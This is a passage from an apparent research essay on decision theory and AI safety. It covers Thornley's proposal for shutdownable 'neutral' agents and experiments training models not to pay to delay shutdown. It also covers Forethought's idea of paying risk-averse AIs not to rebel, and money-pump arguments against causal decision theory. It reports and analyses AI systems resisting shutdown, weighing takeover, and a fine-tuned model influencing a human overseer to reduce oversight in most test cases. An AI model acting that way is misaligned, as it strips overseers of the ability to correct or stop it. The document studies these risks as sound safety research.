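Designers could instead train an agent to dislike tampering with the button. Thornley doubts this would be reliable. An agent that has learned not to block the button could still talk people out of pressing it, build a decoy, or get another agent to interfere. Training against each method in turn might produce separate aversions rather than a general one. Even a general aversion might be too weak when the agent has an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goal.

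Thorstad objects that the first theorem covers only what an agent wants before anyone asks it to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when he asks. Similarly, an AI might prefer to keep running and yet stop on request. A request is also evidence that carrying on could lead to disaster, an idea the off-switch game formalizes. An agent that cares about human wishes would not be indifferent between obeying a request and evading it, so it would violate one of the theorem's conditions.

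Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't show that AI systems would ignore an urgent warning and cause a catastrophe. But both of his replies assume an agent that gives some weight to what people want. Thornley is looking for a safeguard in case training fails to produce such an agent. An AI that cares only about paperclips could understand that its operators expect a disaster, and carry on because the disaster wouldn't reduce the number of paperclips.

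### Thornley's proposal

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, meaning the same number of steps before shutdown. He calls this condition POST. A paperclip-making agent that satisfies POST prefers the trajectory with more paperclips if both end at the same step. If they end at different steps, it has no preference, however many paperclips either contains. Its gaps are therefore much wider than the gap between pistachio and mint, which adding raisins to the mint would close.

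Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them by chance. If an agent satisfies POST and knows exactly what each action will lead to, it picks a trajectory length by chance, then takes the best trajectory of that length.

Thornley argues that gaps in an agent's preferences need not make it resist shutdown about half the time, because a competent agent in the real world is never certain when shutdown will come. Whatever it does, it gives every possible shutdown time some probability, since if it ruled one out completely, no evidence could change its mind. Resisting therefore only shifts probability from some shutdown times to others, and whether the agent resists depends on how it compares lotteries that differ in this way.

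Thornley adds the principle that a competent agent won't spend resources to shift probability from one lottery to another if it has no preference between them. Suppose an ice cream shop picks your flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference among the flavours. You would not pay the owner a dollar to bias the wheel. He expects training to instil this principle, since spending the user's resources on a shift that makes no difference to the user is wasteful.

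The principle, combined with an extension of POST to lotteries, implies what Thornley calls Neutrality. Under Neutrality, if two options give positive probability to the same lengths, and the first is at least as good for every length and better for one, the agent reliably chooses the first, whatever the probabilities of the lengths.

His example is a misaligned agent that cares only about paperclips. It knows that people want to shut it down, and resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip at the first step.

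| | Shutdown after 1 step | Shutdown after 2 steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because allowing gives it one more paperclip at either length.

To extend this beyond the example, Thornley assumes that for every way to resist shutdown, there is a way to allow it that is at least as good for every length and better for at least one. He also assumes that the agent never chooses an option when it prefers another available option. Together, these assumptions imply that the agent never resists shutdown.

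Neutrality alone doesn't settle choices in which one option is better for some lengths and worse for others. Under further conditions, Thornley derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+, which tells the agent to choose the lottery X with the largest value of

u(X given length 1) + u(X given length 2) + …

where the sum covers every length that has positive probability. The probabilities of the lengths drop out, so the agent behaves roughly like a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they will die.

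### The running example

In its original form, the running example has no uncertainty. Suppose stopping leads to a short trajectory and all three commands lead to equally long ones. An agent that satisfies POST and gives each length an equal chance continues half the time, whatever its goals, and then issues its favourite command. With a hundred such commands instead of three, it would still continue half the time, whereas an expected utility maximiser with random goals would continue about 99% of the time. The POST agent's chance of continuing depends on the number of different lengths. If the three commands led to shutdown at three different times, there would be four lengths, and giving each an equal chance would mean continuing 75% of the time.

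Adding uncertainty brings the example closer to the real situation. Suppose the operators have asked for shutdown. If the agent does nothing, it shuts down with probability 90%. If it resists, that falls to 10%, but resisting costs it an amount e of utility whether or not it succeeds. An expected utility maximiser resists when 0.8·(M − u(off)) is greater than e, where M is the highest utility among a, b and c. With independent utilities, uniform between 0 and 1, the results are:

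| Cost of resisting, e | 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility maximiser resists | 75% | 70% | 65% | 27% |
| Neutral agent resists | by chance | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The neutral agent will not resist if resisting involves any loss, however small, even if it would much rather have a than b or c. If resisting involves no loss, the two options are equally good for each length, so the agent may do either. The guarantee therefore depends on resistance always involving some loss.

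### Training agents to be neutral

Ordinary training usually rewards an agent for finding the best length and sticking to it. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward that does the opposite. The agent plays the same small environment many times in a row but can't remember its earlier runs. For collecting a coin of value c on run i, it receives

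λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs in which it chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could have collected at that length. Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one on its first two runs. On the third run, the multiplier is 0.9 for another long trajectory and about 1.11 for a short one. The agent would do best to alternate, but since it can't remember what it did, it has to choose by chance. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that maximises this reward over a series of runs gives every length an equal chance and collects as much as possible at each. They trained simple agents in a single grid, and the agents learned to do roughly this.

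In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the behaviour carries over to new environments. They trained neural networks on 976 small grids and tested them on 200 others. Each grid contained coins and a button that delayed shutdown. "Usefulness" is the average share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the run length it chose. "Neutrality" measures how random its choice of run length is, from 0 for an agent that always picks the same length to 1 for an agent that picks each of two lengths equally often.

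| Training algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.742 | 0.769 |

Cullen and colleagues were surprised by the higher usefulness and suggest that choosing by chance may prevent agents from fitting the training grids too closely. This measure doesn't penalise an agent for choosing a length with few coins, so the table doesn't show that the new agents collect more coins overall.

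Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 multiple-choice versions of the task. On 1,000 new questions, it chose the best short option 564 times and the best long option 436 times. When trained with the ordinary reward, it chose the best long option every time. In a further test, the model could gain a higher reward by influencing a human overseer to reduce oversight. The ordinarily trained model did this in 91% of cases, and the neutral one in 47%. A model that had learned to choose at random would also do this in about 50% of cases.

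A June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a more informative test. The researchers fine-tuned two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 questions about 40 kinds of task, such as writing a policy memo. In all the training questions, the result of each option was certain. The researchers then tested the models on 500 questions with uncertain results, in which the model could give something up to make a later shutdown more likely.

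In one example, the model is drafting a mayor's speech and has a 60% chance of being shut down early and a 40% chance of being shut down late. Its draft would be worth 4 points after an early shutdown and 9 after a late one. The model can spend time to change the odds to 30% and 70%, but the drafts would then be worth 3 and 8. Doing so raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, but it lowers the score for either shutdown time, so a neutral agent should refuse.

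| Model | Average probability of paying | Share of questions where paying is the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 0.620 | 59.4% |
| Qwen, after training | 0.297 | 0.6% |
| Llama, before training | 0.418 | 53.0% |
| Llama, after training | 0.227 | 0.0% |

Coin-tossing doesn't explain this result, since it would have moved both averages towards 0.5. The models seem to have generalised from choosing lengths by chance to not paying to change them, as Thornley's theory predicts. But the theory requires neutral agents never to pay, and these models would still pay in about a quarter of cases if they picked answers at random according to the probabilities they gave them. The questions also stated every probability and score, which a working agent would have to estimate for itself. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for turning recorded runs of an agent into shutdown tests,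 may make it easier to test agents on realistic tasks.

### What neutrality costs, and what commitment could undo

Thorstad argues that neutral agents sacrifice too much performance. He compares them to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off not having paid, whether or not he goes to jail, and ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent in a grid similarly ignores that pressing the delay button would give it time to collect more coins. Even if the long trajectory offered a thousand times as many coins, the agent would still choose the short trajectory half the time.

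Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a driver refuses to pay a shady character to protect his car. The driver's reasoning fails because he would rather pay and keep his windscreen than save the money and lose the windscreen. A POST agent has no comparable preference for a longer life, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. But the user may well have that preference, and Thorstad's objection is strongest from the user's point of view. Outside the grids, a neutral agent wouldn't toss a coin to decide how long to run, but it might not make a detour to recharge its battery either. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, and they plan to test how well neutral agents do by the ordinary standard.

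A less obvious difficulty comes from Wentworth and Lorell's point about commitment. Suppose a neutral paperclip maker will soon learn whether its market is growing or flat, which are equally likely. If it leaves the off switch alone, it has an even chance of a long or a short life in either market. It produces the following amounts:

| | Long life | Short life |
|---|---|---|
| Growing market | 10 | 1 |
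| Flat market | 4 | 3 |
| Average if it leaves the switch alone | 7 | 2 |

The agent could tamper with the switch, using up 0.5 paperclips, to make the probability of a long life 90% in a growing market and 10% in a flat one. The overall chance of a long life would still be one half, but long lives would mostly coincide with growth and short ones with a flat market. After subtracting the 0.5 paperclips, the agent would average 8.9 paperclips in a long life and 2.3 in a short one. Both averages are higher than if it left the switch alone, so Neutrality requires it to prefer tampering.

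If the agent waits until it knows that the market is growing, tampering leaves it 0.5 worse off at either length, so it refuses. It resists shutdown only if it can commit itself in advance or set up a device to act for it. Thornley's theorem doesn't rule out this resistance, because leaving the switch alone is no longer at least as good for every length. But his defence against money pumps relies on agents that can make a plan and stick to it. Designers would need an agent that keeps to plans that prevent losses but doesn't form plans that tie the time of its shutdown to how well things are going.

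## Agents that break the independence axiom or bind themselves to plans

Keeping to a plan protects an agent with gaps in its preferences from losses. It matters just as much for agents that can compare any two options but break the independence axiom. Many people break this axiom when they choose among four lotteries that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In dollars, they pay:

| Lottery | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
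|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 2 | 0 | 5 million | 1 million |
| 3 | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 million | 0 |

Many people prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2 because its payoff is certain. They also prefer lottery 4 to lottery 3, because both will probably pay nothing and lottery 4 has the bigger prize. Lotteries 1 and 2 have the same last column, and so do lotteries 3 and 4. Without that column, each pair offers the same choice between $1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Under independence, anything both lotteries in a pair share, such as the last column, shouldn't affect that choice.

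No utility function fits these preferences. Let $0 have utility 0, $1 million utility 1, and $5 million utility v. Preferring lottery 1 to lottery 2 requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.10·v, so v must be less than 1.1. Preferring lottery 4 to lottery 3 requires 0.10·v > 0.11, so v must be more than 1.1.

Unknown odds can also lead people to break the independence axiom. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", even though adding yellow changes both bets in the same way.

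### Three ways to plan

Suppose an agent has the Allais preferences, and would also take $1 million for certain over a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. It owns a ticket for lottery 3. Before the draw, it can pay $100 to exchange the ticket for lottery 4. After the draw, there is an 89% chance that the ticket pays nothing. Otherwise, if the agent made the exchange, it has a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, and a trader offers to replace this with a certain $1 million for another $100. Before the draw, the agent can also pay $100 to cancel the trader's later offer.

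A naive agent picks the plan that looks best now, without considering whether it will follow through. It buys lottery 4 and intends to keep it, but after a favourable draw it prefers the certain million and pays again to switch. A sophisticated agent foresees this and pays to cancel the offer. A resolute agent buys lottery 4 and turns the offer down.

| Agent | Pays if the ticket loses | Pays after a favourable draw | Prospect after a favourable draw |
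|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | $100 | $200 | $1 million for certain |
| Sophisticated | $200 | $200 | 10-in-11 chance of $5 million |
| Resolute | $100 | $100 | 10-in-11 chance of $5 million |

The naive agent would have done better in every case by keeping its first ticket. The sophisticated agent gets the lottery it wanted, but always ends up with $100 less than if it had refused the later offer. The resolute agent pays only for the exchange.

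Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, bases his defence of independence on the fact that a sophisticated agent that violates it can end up paying unnecessarily. He also gives a version that needs only the Allais preferences. A coin toss gives the agent either lottery 3 or lottery 2, and the agent would then pay to exchange 3 for 4, or 2 for 1. But a toss between lotteries 4 and 1 offers the same chances as a toss between 3 and 2: 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. An agent that foresees these payments will pay a smaller fee in advance to avoid them, although it could have kept the original toss for free.

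Both arguments assume that the rational choice at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach. A resolute agent rejects this assumption, so neither argument works against it. The coherence argument for independence therefore applies only to agents that decide afresh at each step.

### Is it rational to be resolute?

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice as a rational way to plan. Gustafsson replies that it loses its appeal once we ask how it works. After a favourable draw, the agent in the example prefers the certain million, but its plan requires it to refuse. If it refuses while still preferring the million, it acts against its own preference, and it can't justify this by appealing to its ends, because the plan no longer serves them. If adopting the plan changed its preferences, it escaped the loss by giving up the preferences that the money pump argument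 is directed against, which supports the argument. If adopting the plan made it unable to accept the offer, it had the option of binding itself, which the original problem did not include and a trader could charge for.

An agent might also care about how it reached its present position. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, describes a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than choose. Once the coin favours Abigail, she wants Abigail to have the treat and doesn't want to toss again. She seems to care about what might have happened, and rightly so. Gustafsson answers that she cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat fairly" and "Abigail gets the treat unfairly" are different outcomes. He denies that a rational agent could care in the same way about keeping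 to a plan for its own sake, since the reasons for adopting the plan may no longer apply.

This is the strongest case against resolute choice that I know of, but it is awkward to use in an argument about AI. Gustafsson acknowledges that it restricts what a rational agent may care about, which a purely formal decision theory would not do. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows more or less any final goal, which could include keeping one's plans.

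An agent could also accept all of Gustafsson's objections and bind its later self, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Gallow points out that such an agent behaves exactly like a resolute one, which is true if binding costs nothing. If binding costs $100, the agent is in the same position as the sophisticated agent in the table. That loss gives the agent or its designers a reason to make binding cheaper, as well as a reason to make its preferences satisfy independence. Either change would stop the payments, and the money pump gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

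### Do agents still keep their options open?

Gallow finds that both styles of planning lead an expected utility maximiser to favour options that leave more choices later. In his "Take or Wait" problem, an agent sees one prize a day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. In one version, there are five prizes, the agent's desires are random, and it knows the order of the prizes in advance.

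A resolute agent compares whole plans. It has five, one for each prize, and only one of them takes a prize on the first day, so it waits with probability 80%. A sophisticated agent compares the first prize with whichever later prize its future self will like best. The first prize has an even chance of beating any particular rival but only a one-in-five chance of beating all four, so this agent also waits 80% of the time. Gallow uses similar reasoning to argue that agents tend to preserve their own desires. In the running example, both kinds of agent continue 75% of the time if they care only about the final outcome.

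A tendency to keep options open can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow illustrates this with an agent that can either take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because only playing can lead to further choices.

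In a short version of the game, suppose the agent's utilities for the different endings are independent and follow the same normal distribution. If it can play only once, it chooses between two fixed lotteries and plays half the time. If a survivor can play a second time, the agent has two plans that begin with roulette and one that doesn't, and the chance that it plays at the start rises to about 64%. Because its desires are random, it has no particular dislike of death, and the safe option keeps it alive without giving it anything more to do. Tarsney's argument that survival brings power assumed that a surviving agent would have more options than a destroyed one.

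Gallow thinks a sophisticated agent would take the safe option somewhat more often than a resolute one. That doesn't seem right for expected utility maximisers with fixed desires, since they never want to depart from their best plan. Sophisticated and resolute agents should choose differently only if something changes, such as their desires, or if somebody has predicted their choice.

The case for instrumental convergence is weaker when the agent breaks independence, because having more options may then leave it worse off. This happened to the sophisticated agent with Allais preferences that paid $100 to remove an option. Tarsney's proof that extra options never make a position worse assumes that the agent can use the best lottery available, but this agent can't rely on its later self to do so.

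Free information can also harm this agent. Suppose it can choose between lotteries 3 and 4 now, or first learn whether the 89% draw has gone against it. If it waits and the news is good, it will take the certain million, so waiting amounts to choosing lottery 3. It prefers lottery 4, so it would pay to choose before hearing the news. A resolute agent, or one that can bind itself for free, avoids both problems by sticking to its original plan. We can therefore expect agents with almost any goal to value options and information only if they satisfy independence or can commit themselves.

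### Risk aversion and gambles for power

Breaking independence is one way to be cautious about risk, but an expected utility maximiser can be cautious too. If each extra unit of resources adds less utility than the one before, the agent will often prefer a modest certain gain to a gamble with a higher average payoff. The philosopher Lara Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* defends a different kind of caution, which changes the weight of the probabilities. In her theory, a gamble with a probability p of a good result, and otherwise a bad one, has the value

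u(bad) + r(p)·(u(good) − u(bad))

where r is a function that describes the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of that improvement.

This kind of weighting can produce the Allais preferences. Suppose $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has a utility of 2. With squared weights, lottery 1 is worth 1 and lottery 2 is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, while lottery 3 is worth 0.0121 and lottery 4 is worth 0.02, so the agent prefers lottery 1 to lottery 2 and lottery 4 to lottery 3.

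The two kinds of caution lead to different choices when an agent can gamble for power. Suppose it can either have 1 unit of resources for certain or try to seize 100 units, with a 50% chance of success and nothing if it fails.

| Agent | Value of 1 unit for certain | Value of a 50% chance of 100 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility equal to resources, x | 1 | 50 | gambles |
| Utility x/(1 + x) | 0.5 | 0.495 | declines |
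| Utility x, squared probability weights | 1 | 25 | gambles |

Squared weights make the agent more cautious, but it will still take the gamble for any prize larger than 4. An agent that uses the plain average will take it for any prize larger than 2. The agent with utility x/(1 + x) would refuse however large the prize, because its utility never reaches 1 and a single unit already gives it a utility of 1/2.

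This agent satisfies the axioms, but the upper limit on its utility protects us from it. Like Tarsney's easy-to-please agent, a coherent agent need not gamble for power if it can get most of what it wants without doing so. But the limit doesn't protect us if the gamble is likely enough to succeed. With a 51% chance of success, the same agent would try for the 100 units, because its expected utility would be 0.505 if it tried and 0.5 if it didn't.

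### Paying AI systems not to rebel

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes to use this kind of caution as a safeguard. Developers would train AI systems to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power, and then pay them to cooperate. The target is constant absolute risk aversion, with a utility function such as

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01·w)

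where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Suppose an AI gives rebellion a 50% chance of success, with nothing if it fails, and gives a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. Cooperating is better if 0.51·u(payment) is greater than 0.50, which requires about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year. An AI whose utility was proportional to its resources would want more than half the universe.

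Forethought prefers this function to Buchak's weighting because the function has an upper limit and satisfies all the standard axioms, so the usual money pumps give the AI no reason to abandon it. An AI with this function also doesn't take bigger risks as it gets richer, and trainers can tell which choice to reward without knowing how much wealth the AI thinks it has.

Designers have a lot of room to make an AI less risk-averse than they intended. An AI that was 10,000 times less risk-averse would need about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, to cooperate, which could still be worth paying for superhuman work. Making the AI too risk-averse is also a problem, because a very risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

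The most obvious objection is that an AI powerful enough to be nearly sure of victory would still rebel. Forethought accepts this and hopes to make deals with earlier systems, which could reveal their own misalignment or help align their successors. A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that such deals would prevent the failed rebellions that might warn us, leaving only the successful ones. The reply was that an AI that accepts payment to reveal its misalignment provides a similar warning without the damage. I find that only partly reassuring, because the AI must accept the offer before it becomes confident of winning.

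Paying for good work is also hard if nobody can recognise it. A misaligned AI could hand over flawed safety research and still be paid. Forethought suggests auditing some of the work, or promising to pay later, when people can judge it better. If payment came five years later, the $394 would have to rise to about $633. Outsiders could also try to bribe the AI, but it would refuse even an enormous bribe if it thought the bribe was less likely to arrive than its wages.

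More troublingly, this utility function has no lower limit. Forethought describes an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, with the same utility function applied to the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. If an AI cared about human welfare in this way, it might disobey instructions that carried a tiny risk of disaster, or even try to cause human extinction to rule out something worse. Forethought therefore advises against combining this risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare. Payment helps somewhat, because the AI can use its wages to make a disaster slightly less bad, and it values this almost as much as preventing the disaster. This makes the proposal safer for an AI whose goal is to follow instructions within limits.

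It is also unclear whether caution learned from small gambles would extend to an opportunity to take over. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make caution more general. They wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models, two Qwen and two Gemma, to behave as though a description were always in their instructions. The training used 960 open-ended situations and left out the format of the main test, in which a model chooses between gambles with stated odds.

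In one test question, the model has $70,000 and must choose between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. With either gamble, it otherwise loses the $70,000. The target utility function favours the first gamble because it has the smaller chance of a loss. The Gemma models learned to choose this way about as often as they did when given the description, while the Qwen models improved much less.

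Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format, for example by replacing numbers with words such as "likely" or having the model act through a software tool. The best Qwen models made the target choice in 90% and 95% of cases on average, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on the original format. With Gemma, direct training did as well or better. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of caution. All four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards.

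These results suggest that training can instil general caution more easily than a precise utility function. That may be enough for the proposal, which only needs the AI to prefer a likely payment to a less likely successful takeover. But the models chose between imaginary sums of money, and, as Forethought acknowledges, nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over.

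## Causal and evidential agents

To calculate expected utility, an agent needs to know how likely each result is if it performs a given act. That likelihood can mean two things when the act is evidence about something the agent can't affect, such as a prediction already made or the choice of another copy of the agent. Decision theorists have argued for more than fifty years about which meaning a rational agent should use. The question is more pressing for AI systems than for people, because others can copy a program, read its code, and run it in advance to see what it will do.

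### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the standard example in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the $1 million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

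An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose effects have the highest expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, it takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is in the opaque box and taking both yields an extra $1,000 either way. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about the world. It takes only the opaque box, because learning that it had done so would make it almost certain that the million is there.

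The table uses the 99% accuracy that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares assume in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). The CDT agent in the table thinks the million is as likely to be there as not.

| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value for an EDT agent | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Expected value for a CDT agent | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The CDT agent always prefers taking both boxes by $1,000, because a different estimate of the probability that the opaque box contains the money would change both expected payoffs by the same amount. EDT favours taking only the opaque box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

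In Newcomb's problem, agents that take one box usually end up richer. Defenders of causal decision theory (CDT) reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that an agent facing an empty box does best to take the $1,000. Others have dismissed the problem as science fiction. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that a predictor using only existing technology could examine people and rely on statistical patterns to become accurate enough for causal and evidential decision theory to give different answers. Neal argues that taking both boxes is clearly right in that case.

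An agent is much easier to predict when it is a program. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) point out in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that anyone who knows a deterministic program's source code can predict its behaviour perfectly.

### One sum, two readings

Both theories maximise Gallow's sum of D(W)·P_A(W), in which the desirability of each possible world W is weighted by its probability given the act A. They differ over how to work out that probability:

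- **EDT** uses the conditional probability of W given that the agent does A.
- **CDT** starts from the agent's present beliefs. For each way V the world might be, it takes the probability that W would result if the agent did A in V. It then averages these figures, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each V is.

In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are part of V, so a CDT agent assigns them the same probability whichever act it is considering. For an EDT agent, that probability changes with the act.

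*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) calls a problem "Newcomblike" when an act provides evidence about the world beyond its causal effects. When an act provides no such evidence, the causal and evidential readings give the same probabilities. Most of the models discussed so far are not Newcomblike. In a Markov decision process, for instance, the next state depends only on the current state and action, so nothing in the environment can respond to a forecast of the agent's choice. Nobody predicts or copies the agent in the running example either, so causal and evidential agents both continue with probability 3/4 if they care only about the final outcome. Gallow's results about one-off decisions hold under both theories because the proofs work for any P_A.

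Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a third reading, functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent treats its decision procedure as a mathematical function and chooses the output that would have the best results. If the predictor ran the same function to make the forecast, the output determines both the forecast and the choice, so the agent takes one box.

FDT differs from EDT in cases like the smoking lesion problem. In this imaginary case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. EDT seems to imply that people shouldn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. FDT, like CDT, implies that someone who enjoys smoking should smoke, since the lesion doesn't depend on the output of anyone's decision procedure.

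FDT requires saying what depends on a function's output, which is difficult. A deterministic program will take only one action, so asking what would follow if it took another means reasoning about a logical impossibility. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, ask whether a program counts as a copy if it runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or if it does the same thing only 98% of the time. They had no general answer. A later post, *operationalizing fdt*, considers several definitions, including one based on how much information the arguments about two computations share.

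### What the coherence theorems leave open

Omohundro's conclusion that a coherent agent maximises expected utility leaves open whether that is causal or evidential expected utility. The theorems that derive probabilities from preferences don't settle this either.

Leonard Savage's theorem starts from a set of states and treats an act as a rule that assigns an outcome to each state. If the agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, it maximises expected utility using the same state probabilities for every act. If the states in Newcomb's problem are "the million is there" and "the million is not there", taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each state, so the agent takes both. But if the states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", neither act is better in both states, and an agent that is 99% confident in the predictor takes one box. The theorem applies to both descriptions,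 so someone has to decide beforehand which states count as independent of the act. CDT and EDT disagree about which ones do.

The theorem by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey doesn't separate acts from states. The agent ranks propositions, including propositions about its own acts, by how much it would like them to be true. Wolfgang Schwarz's course notes, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, give the resulting rule for any set of possibilities S₁, S₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true:

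U(A) = U(A and S₁)·P(S₁ given A) + U(A and S₂)·P(S₂ given A) + …

An agent that picks the act with the highest U(A) follows evidential decision theory (EDT). Schwarz notes that even causal decision theorists tend to accept U(A) as a measure of how desirable a proposition is. But they deny that an agent should choose its acts by that measure, and the axioms don't show that it should.

### Taking money from causal agents

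If we can't use the theorems to decide between the theories, we might be able to decide by asking which agents can be made to lose money. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take one or neither, and cannot randomise. The day before, the seller predicted the choice with 75% accuracy and put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take.

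Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains the money only 25% of the time, so buying loses an average of 25 cents and an EDT agent declines to buy. A CDT agent uses the probabilities it assigns before taking its own choice into account. The seller must have filled at least one box, so the probabilities that the two boxes contain money add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Buying that box appears to be worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so the agent buys it. After paying, the agent believes, as the seller does, that the box is probably empty.

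Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The CDT agent foresees that it will buy a box on Tuesday and lose an average of 25 cents, so it pays. This strategy is dominated, since refusing both offers would have cost nothing. The philosopher Arif Ahmed also describes guaranteed losses for CDT agents. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, he blames these losses on the idea that an agent can ignore evidence about its own acts that any observer can see.

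An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) can have complete and transitive preferences, satisfy independence, and still lose money. This is a problem for the coherence argument. If the threat of loss pushes advanced agents to maximise expected utility, it should also push them away from CDT, at least if they often meet people who can predict them.

### How causalists reply

The agent's best defence would be to act unpredictably, but the seller only has to predict slightly better than chance. If she predicts which box the agent will take with probability 1/2 + ε, she profits on average by putting any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the box she expects the agent to leave. People are often predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite a rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

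Tossing a coin to choose a box would help the agent if the seller couldn't predict the result. But CDT never strictly prefers a coin toss to choosing a box directly, and a seller who can see the agent toss the coin can then empty both boxes.

Schwarz defends a different version of CDT, in which an option is rational only if it is still the best one when the agent is about to choose it. No option in the seller's game passes this test. If the agent is about to buy one box, the other looks better, and if it is about to buy nothing, both boxes look good. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz says the rational response is to remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the agent takes a box at random, gains 50 cents on average, and does better than an EDT agent. If she can foresee it, no choice is stable, but Schwarz thinks buying nothing is still intuitively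 better than buying a box. He adds that an agent that knows it is inclined to foolishly buy a box may be right to pay the 20 cents.

In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow examines whether CDT leads to exploitation, using a harder case for this version with three boxes, A, B and C, in a cycle. The agent picks a box, and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A predictor has forecast which box the agent will end up with, and has put nothing in that box, $100 in the next, and a debt of $100 in the one before. Whether or not the agent expects to swap, the next box is worth $100 more than the one it holds, so a CDT agent always pays $60 to swap. If the predictor is never wrong, the CDT agent ends up with an empty box and loses $60, while an EDT agent keeps its first box and loses nothing.

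Gallow compares this to a tragedy of the commons between the agent's earlier and later selves. Schwarz doubts the comparison, because both selves want to maximise the total payoff. He argues that the game favours EDT agents from the start, as Newcomb's problem does, because the predictor puts a debt in the agent's first box if she expects the agent to swap.

This may mean that CDT is not irrational, but the agent still loses $60. A system that can modify itself, or a developer who pays for its losses, would have a reason to change how the system decides. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention changes that would keep part of CDT. An agent that chose a whole plan on Monday would avoid the 20-cent fee, though it would still buy a box if Tuesday's offer were its only decision. An agent that judged each option by the least favourable of several probability estimates would refuse to buy and still take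 both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The threat of exploitation therefore doesn't determine what should replace CDT.

### Paying to stay ignorant

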